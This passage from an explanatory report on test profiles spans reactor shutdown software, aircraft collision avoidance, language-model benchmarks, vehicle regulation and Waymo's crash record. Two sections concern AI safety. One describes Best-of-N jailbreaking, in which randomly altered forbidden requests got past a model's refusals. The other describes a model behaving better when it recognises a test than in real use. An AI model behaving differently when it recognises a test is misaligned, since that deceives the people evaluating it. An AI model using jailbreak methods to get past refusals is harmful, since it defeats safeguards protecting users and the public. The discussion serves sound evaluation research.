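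Civil aviation's software guidelines instead set out good development practice and contain no numerical target, because their drafters concluded that no available method of estimating software errors was trustworthy enough. Littlewood and Strigini object that civil aviation still requires the very low failure probability, which good practice can't demonstrate. Butler and Finelli see only two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on confirming it by experiment, and they dislike both.

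Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, so a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

### Nuclear protection systems

A reactor's protection software is one of the easier systems to test, because it acts only when something else has gone wrong. Suppose the plant needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, and the software fails in one of 10,000 such demands. The plant then has an unprotected emergency about once in 100,000 years, or roughly once in a billion hours. That is about the rate required of airliner systems, but engineers can test for it with tens of thousands of simulated demands instead of billions of hours. Butler and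 Finelli accept that this works in principle for any system that rarely receives inputs and is quick to test. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs per second, so the method doesn't help there.

Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach*, carried out such a test for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their system controls an experimental cooling loop in a test reactor in Idaho, and orders a shutdown if pressure, temperature or flow in the loop becomes abnormal. The method works as follows:

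1. The reactor's existing risk assessment lists the combinations of component failures that would call for a shutdown, with the frequency of each. The researchers took the top 200 combinations and drew 10,000 samples from them in proportion to frequency.
2. Thirteen small probability models supply the physical details. For example, a failing valve may take anywhere from 15 to 45 seconds to close, with every value equally likely.
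3. A simulation of the loop calculates how pressure, temperature and flow would develop in each case.
4. A computer feeds these values to the real control system as electrical signals, and records whether and when it orders a shutdown.

The goal was a failure probability of one in 10,000. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before testing, 10,000 tests without a failure give an average estimate of 1/10,002, which meets the goal.

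An average estimate is a fairly weak claim, however, because under the same assumptions there is only a 63 per cent probability that the true value is below one in 10,000. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit is three in 10,000, and lowering it to the goal of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests.

### Which results count as failures?

Chu and colleagues had to run the 10,000 cases twice. In the first run, the system ordered 27 shutdowns later than expected and 964 earlier, and in one case it seemed not to order a shutdown. The researchers couldn't reproduce that case and attributed it to the test equipment. They then removed artificial noise from the signals, calibrated the equipment and changed how they judged the timing. In the second run, 9,939 shutdowns came within the expected time, 45 seemed late and 16 seemed early. They attributed these 61 discrepancies to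 inaccuracies in the modules that carry the signals, and counted no failures.

Their explanation is plausible, since the limit for a late shutdown was stricter than the system's own design requirements. But the result depends entirely on that explanation being right. One real failure would double the estimated failure probability, and 45 would make it 46 times the goal. Misjudging even one anomaly could therefore invalidate a claim that the failure probability is one in 10,000.

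The profile can also be no more accurate than the risk assessment behind it. The tests covered only full power and 200 combinations of failures. The simulation approximated faults in the outer cooling circuits, although these faults may be the most common reason for a shutdown. Chu and colleagues present the work as a demonstration and say that others could use more combinations.

Unlike a road traffic profile, this one is calculated rather than recorded. Emergencies at one reactor are too rare to count, so engineers derive their frequency from the failure rates of valves, pumps and sensors, which fail often enough to have records. This works because a plant has a known list of parts, whereas there is no comparable list of the ways a driver can misjudge a gap.

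### Aircraft encounters

Collision avoidance systems on aircraft warn pilots about nearby traffic and tell them to climb or descend. Like a reactor's protection system, they matter only in rare situations, but for aircraft, researchers can model those situations from recordings. *Airspace Encounter Models for Estimating Collision Risk* (Kochenderfer et al., 2010) describes the best-known models for American airspace, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from aircraft tracks recorded by a large network of radars.

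The models describe an aircraft by a few variables, such as altitude, airspeed, climb rate and turn rate. A Bayesian network gives the probability of each combination of starting values, and a second network gives the probability of each change from one moment to the next. To create an encounter, a computer generates two tracks and positions them so that the aircraft pass close to each other.

Two pilots flying without air traffic control usually don't know about each other until they are close, so the model draws their tracks independently. If a controller is directing at least one of them, the two tracks are related, so the researchers estimate them jointly from recorded encounters.

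The researchers use importance sampling, with weights that must also account for speed. Aircraft closing at 400 knots cover twice as much airspace per hour as aircraft closing at 200, so with equal traffic they have twice as many encounters.

The simulation then runs each encounter once with the collision avoidance system and once without it. The usual criterion is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If $w_i$ is the weight of encounter $i$, and $N_i$ is 1 when it ends in a near collision and 0 otherwise, the risk ratio is

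$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,N_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_i w_i\,N_i^{\text{without}}}$$

A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes nine tenths of the near collisions. The numerator also includes near collisions that the system causes, for instance by telling a pilot to climb into the other aircraft's path.

The table shows an invented case.

| Encounter | Share | Near collision without the system | Near collision with the system |
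|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft in level flight | 70% | 2% | 0.05% |
| One climbing or descending | 29% | 3% | 0.3% |
| One manoeuvring unexpectedly at the last moment | 1% | 5% | 4% |

With these shares, the risk ratio is 0.07. If each type counted equally, the ratio would be 0.44, and the system would look far less useful than it is. If late manoeuvres made up 5 per cent of encounters and level flight 66 per cent, it would be 0.13.

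One advantage of the risk ratio over a failure rate is that researchers need only the relative frequencies of different encounters. If encounters of every type become twice as frequent, the numerator and denominator both double and the ratio stays the same. Researchers still need the number of encounters per flight hour to predict how many near collisions will happen.

Aviation has much better data for this purpose than road traffic. A radar follows every aircraft in range that carries a working transponder, so the recordings don't depend on volunteers. An aircraft in open sky also has far fewer vehicles and obstacles near it than a car does. But radars typically update a position only every five to twelve seconds, so they blur short manoeuvres, and they miss many low-flying aircraft. An encounter model may describe airliners very well but gliders or small drones poorly.

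### Benchmarks for language models

Developers test language models, the systems behind chatbots, on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions or requests. A model might give harmful answers to 2 per cent of the 1,000 dangerous requests in a safety benchmark. This figure doesn't measure how often the model gives harmful answers in use, because that also depends on how often people make such requests.

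Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of the dangerous requests in a benchmark, and receives a billion requests a day from users. If one in 100,000 of those requests is dangerous, and the benchmark represents the dangerous ones well, the chatbot gives 200 harmful answers a day. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, it gives 20,000. The benchmark score is the same in both cases. It also doesn't cover harm from ordinary requests, such as a wrong answer about a drug dose.

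A company that runs a chatbot is in some ways better placed than a carmaker, because every request passes through its own computers. It can take a random sample of conversations and count the harmful answers, as far as privacy rules allow and reviewers can recognise harm. Outsiders can study only the conversations that users agree to share. *WildChat* (2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to be recorded. These users probably ask fewer private questions than others, and researchers can't tell from the dataset how many fewer.

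Logs are less useful for testing an unreleased model. Developers can give it the opening requests from old conversations, but later messages respond to what the old model said. If the new model is more willing to discuss chemistry, users may ask it more chemistry questions. The model's behavior therefore partly determines its profile, as it does for a car that lingers in blind spots.

### Forecasting rare answers

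The rule of three also applies to a random sample of conversations, so a developer who reads 10,000 of them will almost certainly miss an answer that occurs once in ten million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to overcome this limit by using more information from each request. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request may produce a harmful answer only some of the time. They estimate the probability $p$ that a request produces the harmful answer, even when $p$ is far too small for that answer to appear in an ordinary test.

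They then look at the requests with the highest probabilities. As the number of requests grows, the largest $p$ among them grows in a predictable way. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records, suggests that the upper tail follows a straight line:

$$\log P(S > s) \approx b - k\,s, \qquad S = -\log(-\log p)$$

The developers fit $b$ and $k$ to the most dangerous test requests and extend the line to the number of requests they expect in use. Jones and colleagues report that this method can forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they tested.

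The forecast is sensitive to $k$. Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 test requests has a $p$ of 0.001 per cent, and $k$ is 5. The formula then predicts that the most dangerous of a million requests will produce the harmful answer about 6 per cent of the time, even though the small test would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers. But if developers estimate $k$ from only the ten most dangerous requests, its standard error is roughly 30 per cent, and the forecast could plausibly be from 2 to 22 per cent. Developers can use such a forecast as a warning of a problem, but not to certify a rate.

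The method also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and that the tail is smooth. The tail won't be smooth if a few requests work by a different mechanism, such as a string of nonsense characters that stops the model from refusing.

### Users who search for failures

A language model's profile is much harder to know than a car's or a reactor's because some people want the model to fail. If a harmful answer has a one-in-10,000 chance per attempt, a user who writes a program to try 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting it at least once. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tested this approach by sending models randomly altered versions of forbidden requests, with changes such as shuffled letters and odd capitals. With 10,000 versions per request, the attack succeeded for 89 per cent of requests to GPT-4o.

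Successful attacks also spread. Once somebody publishes a request that works, people can go from never sending it to sending it thousands of times a day, and the bounds that allow for a wrong profile don't cover a change that large. Developers who worry about attackers can instead report how many attempts, or how many hours of skilled work, testers needed to get a harmful answer. That claim doesn't need a profile, but it depends on how good the testers were.

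Road traffic has a mild version of this problem if drivers learn that automated vehicles always give way. But a driver who cuts in has to be in the right place and takes a physical risk, while attacking a chatbot takes almost no effort or money and can be done from anywhere.

### Models that recognise a test

Importance weights can't correct for a system that behaves differently in tests than in use. A language model may do this because the text it receives can reveal that it is in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it doesn't detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects 80 per cent of tests, the developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of only 0.2 per cent.

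*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, which means it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83 per cent of the time. Humans scored 0.92.

The experiment amounts to a classifier two-sample test, with the model under test as the classifier. By a standard geometric argument, an AUC of 0.83 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.42 between the two sets of transcripts, so the tests were clearly unrepresentative. The result doesn't show that the models behaved worse in real use, since a model can recognise a test without behaving differently.

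Ordinary software can also detect a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce their pollution only then, and researchers caught it by measuring exhaust on the road. For language models, the closest equivalent to those road measurements is testing on real conversations. This is safe enough when the worst outcome is a rude answer. But if a model can send emails or move money, developers have to simulate the consequences, and the model may again be able to detect the test.

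### What makes a profile knowable?

The fields differ mainly in what produces the inputs and whether it reacts to the system.

| Field | What produces the inputs | Where the probabilities come from | Does it react to the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection | Failures of known components | Failure records and a model of the plant | Hardly |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Pilots and controllers | Radar tracks | Somewhat |
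| Automated driving | Drivers, pedestrians, roads and weather | Recordings of a small part of traffic | Yes, and drivers can learn |
| Language models | Anyone who can type | Logs of earlier use | Yes, and some users look for failures |

The reactor's profile is probably more dependable than a language model's, even though language model companies have far more records of use than the Idaho researchers had of reactor emergencies. Publishing a weakness in a language model can lead more people to exploit it, while a valve doesn't fail more often because someone has published a weakness in the shutdown software.

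For language models, it therefore makes sense to divide the profile between ordinary users and determined attackers. Most users aren't trying to cause a failure, and developers can estimate how often their requests occur from recent logs, as a carmaker would from recent traffic. Determined attackers' requests have no stable frequencies, because attackers choose them to suit the developer's current defences.

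## What do regulators ask for, and what do robotaxi operators report?

The main standards and laws for automated vehicles call for developers to cover a range of scenarios or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. None sets a threshold for how closely the distribution of test scenarios must match the distribution in operation. Once a fleet is in service, analysts can calculate its crash rate without estimating how often each scenario occurs, because the vehicles encounter scenarios at their real frequency. Analysts also need a fair human crash rate to compare it with.

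### What the rules say about likelihood

| Instrument | Must tests cover certain scenarios? | Role of scenario probability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, on hazards without a malfunction | Yes, and developers must look for unknown ones | Needed if the developer sets a numerical risk target |
| ISO 34502, on scenario-based testing | Yes, if foreseeable and preventable | Helps decide what is foreseeable |
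| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in vehicles | Datasets should be complete | Datasets should be representative |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles | Yes, including a minimum list | Needed to argue that a numerical risk target is met |
| EU AI Act, Article 10, on data for high-risk AI | No list | Data must be "sufficiently representative" |
| UN rules on automated driving, adopted in 2026 | Yes, in simulation, on tracks and on roads | Left largely to the manufacturer's safety argument |
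| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No list | None stated |
| US Standing General Order | No | None, as it covers only crash reports |

ISO 21448 comes closest to asking for probabilities. Developers set an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is acceptable, and a validation target, which states what evidence will show that they have met it. The criterion can be qualitative. For developers who choose a number, an annex breaks the rate of harm into factors:

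$$A_H = R_{HB} \times P_E \times P_C \times P_S$$

Here $A_H$ is the acceptable rate of harm and $R_{HB}$ is the rate of a hazardous behaviour, such as braking hard for no reason. $P_E$ is the probability that the vehicle is then in a scenario where the behaviour can cause harm, $P_C$ is the probability that nobody prevents the accident, and $P_S$ is the probability that the accident causes the harm in question.

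Suppose a developer accepts one injury from needless braking per ten million hours of driving. Another car follows closely 5 per cent of the time, its driver fails to react in 10 per cent of those cases, and 20 per cent of the resulting collisions injure someone. The vehicle can then brake needlessly at most once in 10,000 hours, and by the rule of three the developer needs about 30,000 hours without such an event to show this. If cars really follow closely 20 per cent of the time, the developer needs about 120,000 hours. The standard leaves it to developers to justify these probabilities.

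ISO 34502 uses probability mainly to decide which scenarios to include. A vehicle should avoid collisions in every scenario that is reasonably foreseeable and that a competent and careful human driver could handle. Engineers can use recorded traffic to set the limits of what is foreseeable, but there is no universal cut-off. If they keep the middle 99 per cent of values for each of three independent cut-in parameters, 3 per cent of cut-ins fall outside the limits. At TNO's rate of 4.6 cut-ins per hour, a car would meet one of these about every seven hours. Within the limits, a vehicle has to avoid a collision whether the cut-in is an everyday one or one in a thousand.

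EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. To show by driving alone that a vehicle meets this figure, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death. Before launch, manufacturers therefore have to combine test results with estimates of how often scenarios occur, but the regulation prescribes no method for estimating those frequencies.

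Article 10 of the AI Act also requires data to reflect the geographical setting in which people will use a system, but it doesn't define "sufficiently". The article doesn't apply directly to vehicles covered by EU type-approval law, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

### The new UN rules, and Britain and America

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026. One is a UN Regulation, numbered 185 in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), under which countries approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

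Reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says they should take effect within about a month of adoption, while an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date seems more plausible for the UN Regulation because countries normally have six months to object to a new regulation.

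According to WAM, an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers have to test it in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor it after launch. They also present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the draft does not set a single performance threshold.

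Assessors then run their own confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) proposes that they choose scenarios based on the system, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. These tests can expose a false claim, but they can't provide a failure rate on their own. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) would add advice on evidence, and that advice could eventually include a method for estimating how often scenarios occur.

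Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. As of June 2025, the government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard tests automated driving against a set of scenarios. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, requires operators to report crashes under its Standing General Order. But no national rule requires them to report their mileage (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*), so outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that volunteer it.

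### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo does publish its mileage. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
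|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

These intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes in each row (about 3, 182 and 80). They leave out the uncertainty in the human benchmark, which is larger.

The reduction varies a lot between crash types. Waymo vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that the benchmark predicts. This is a 96 per cent reduction, the same as Waymo gave for the peer-reviewed study. Waymo vehicles also had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the figures count every crash regardless of fault, and many of these vehicles were probably hit from behind.

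The overall figure also depends on where the fleet drives. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction relative to the benchmark is 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounts for 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected at benchmark rates. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be 73 per cent instead of 82.

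### How to match the benchmark to the robotaxis' roads

Robotaxis go where customers want to go, which is often the busy centre of a city, where human drivers crash more often too. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for this as follows:

1. Its researchers take police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road it uses, without freeways.
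2. For injury crashes, they assume that police records miss 32 per cent, so they divide the recorded rate by 0.68.
3. They divide the map into small cells and work out the human crash rate in each.
4. They average the cells, weighting each by its share of Waymo's miles.

If cell $g$ has $C_g$ human crashes in $V_g$ miles of human driving, and a share $a_g$ of Waymo's miles, the benchmark is

$$b = \sum_g a_g\,\frac{C_g}{V_g}$$

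This is importance weighting again, applied to human crashes. Suppose people drive 20 per cent of their miles in the centre of a city, where they crash 6 times per million miles, and the rest in suburbs, where they crash 1.5 times per million miles. Their average is 2.4 crashes per million miles. If a fleet drives 70 per cent of its miles in the centre, weighting the human crash rates by the fleet's mix of miles gives a matched benchmark of 4.65. A fleet that crashes 1.2 times per million miles is then 50 per cent below the human average and 74 per cent below the matched benchmark.

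The actual adjustment is smaller. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), by the Waymo researchers who developed the method, reports that it raised San Francisco's benchmarks by 10 to 47 per cent, depending on crash severity. If the largest increase applied to the current injury benchmark, removing it would lower Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in the city from 90 to 85 per cent. The reweighting therefore explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

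The method can't yet match the time of day in every city, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo notes that crash rates are generally higher late at night. If its vehicles drive more at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low, which is unfair to Waymo. The cells also don't separate easy from difficult driving on the same street.

### Which crashes count?

Operators have had to report even slight contact, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police. To account for this, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the operators' descriptions of 977 incidents. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the vehicle had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on its side.

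Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Of 372 crashes, they considered 25 clearly reportable, 39 possibly reportable and 308 not reportable. Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate 88 per cent lower than the human one, and counting all 372 would make it 83 per cent higher. The second comparison would be invalid because it sets scratches against police-reported crashes, which is why raw crash reports can't be used. The operators' reports are consistent with the researchers' judgements, mentioning police involvement in 68 per cent of the crashes rated reportable but only 16 per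 cent of those rated not reportable.

Teoh and colleagues pooled the human miles from all four cities, although Los Angeles accounts for 41 per cent of the human miles and only 10 per cent of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there makes little difference, lowering the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68 to 67 per cent.

Differences within a city matter more. In San Francisco, the IIHS study found a reduction of only 35 per cent. Its benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. That benchmark is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's current one is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 3.6 must come from the choice of area, the reweighting and other differences, such as the years covered. Waymo's closer matching is better in principle, because its vehicles mostly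 drove in the dense city. But with a gap this large, the exact percentage for San Francisco is unreliable. Waymo publishes the mileage and crash counts for each cell, so outsiders can check its calculation.

The correction for unreported crashes is uncertain because it is a national estimate and reporting may differ between cities. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag figures, which Waymo doesn't correct, also show an 82 per cent reduction.

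### Average drivers and empty cars

The UN and British rules refer to a competent driver, but Waymo's benchmark is the average of everyone on the road, including people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that the average shows how its vehicles change current road safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair, but they don't settle whether its vehicles meet the legal standard. If careful drivers had half the average injury crash rate, Waymo's reduction relative to them would be 64 per cent.

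Newer cars are another possible benchmark, because they have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. It gives reductions of 88 per cent in property damage claims and 92 per cent in injury claims compared with all drivers. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions are 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

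Robotaxis also often drive empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty vehicle. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, compares crashes of several operators' driverless vehicles with a national sample of crashes of human-driven vehicles. Among crashes above a certain severity, 28 per cent of those with driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of those with human drivers. For occupied driverless vehicles, the share was 44 per cent, so empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the gap.

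By a rough calculation, the reduction would fall from 82 to 72 per cent if filling every Waymo raised its injury crashes in the same proportion. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This is a good reply, and the IIHS study supports it. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes in which nobody was hurt was 63 per cent below the human rate, and empty vehicles can hardly explain that gap.

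Jang also found that towing is a poor sign of a severe crash. Operators reported 791 crashes in which only their own vehicle needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did, although the automated vehicle was usually the one that was hit. Fleets tow vehicles that can't resume driving by themselves, even after light damage. When Jang counted any towed vehicle as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, but none were left when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

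### New software and rare deaths

Waymo's figures combine many software versions. The company argues that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown so fast, and that splitting the data would make the results less precise. The fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total does come from the following six months.

But a pooled crash rate can hide a problem with a new version. If a new version tripled the injury crash rate over its first ten million miles, it would cause about 13 extra injury crashes, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent. Waymo says it assesses each new version separately before release, using simulation and other methods. The pooled rate therefore supports the claim that Waymo's past releases were safe on average, but Waymo still relies on tests to claim that the next one is safe.

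Waymo doesn't report a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once in 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo vehicles had been involved in three, chance could easily explain the difference. But a reduction as large as the 95 per cent for serious injuries would probably be detectable by now. Waymo's category of serious or fatal crashes contains only about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, not counting any for which it hasn't obtained a police report.

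### What does this say about a new city?

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other operators or to places where Waymo hasn't yet driven. Waymo argues that its record also builds confidence in its process for approving new launches. The similar injury rates in five quite different areas support this argument to some extent. But Waymo chose those areas and when to launch in each. None of them gets much snow, so the fleet data contain no crash rate that anyone could reweight for a city with snowy winters.

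Even if the vehicles drive equally well in a new city, the percentage reduction will probably change with the human benchmark. At Waymo's average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the reduction would be about two thirds in a city with a human benchmark of 2, and 90 per cent in one with a benchmark of 6.7.

Evidence from Atlanta itself accumulates faster for injury crashes in general than for serious ones. Waymo (2026) reports a statistically significant 86 per cent reduction in injury crashes after 5.4 million miles there. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a 30 per cent chance of having none. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in the city and listed a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes. The expected number for human drivers was then about 1.9, so a fleet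 no safer than they are would still have a 15 per cent chance of the same result.
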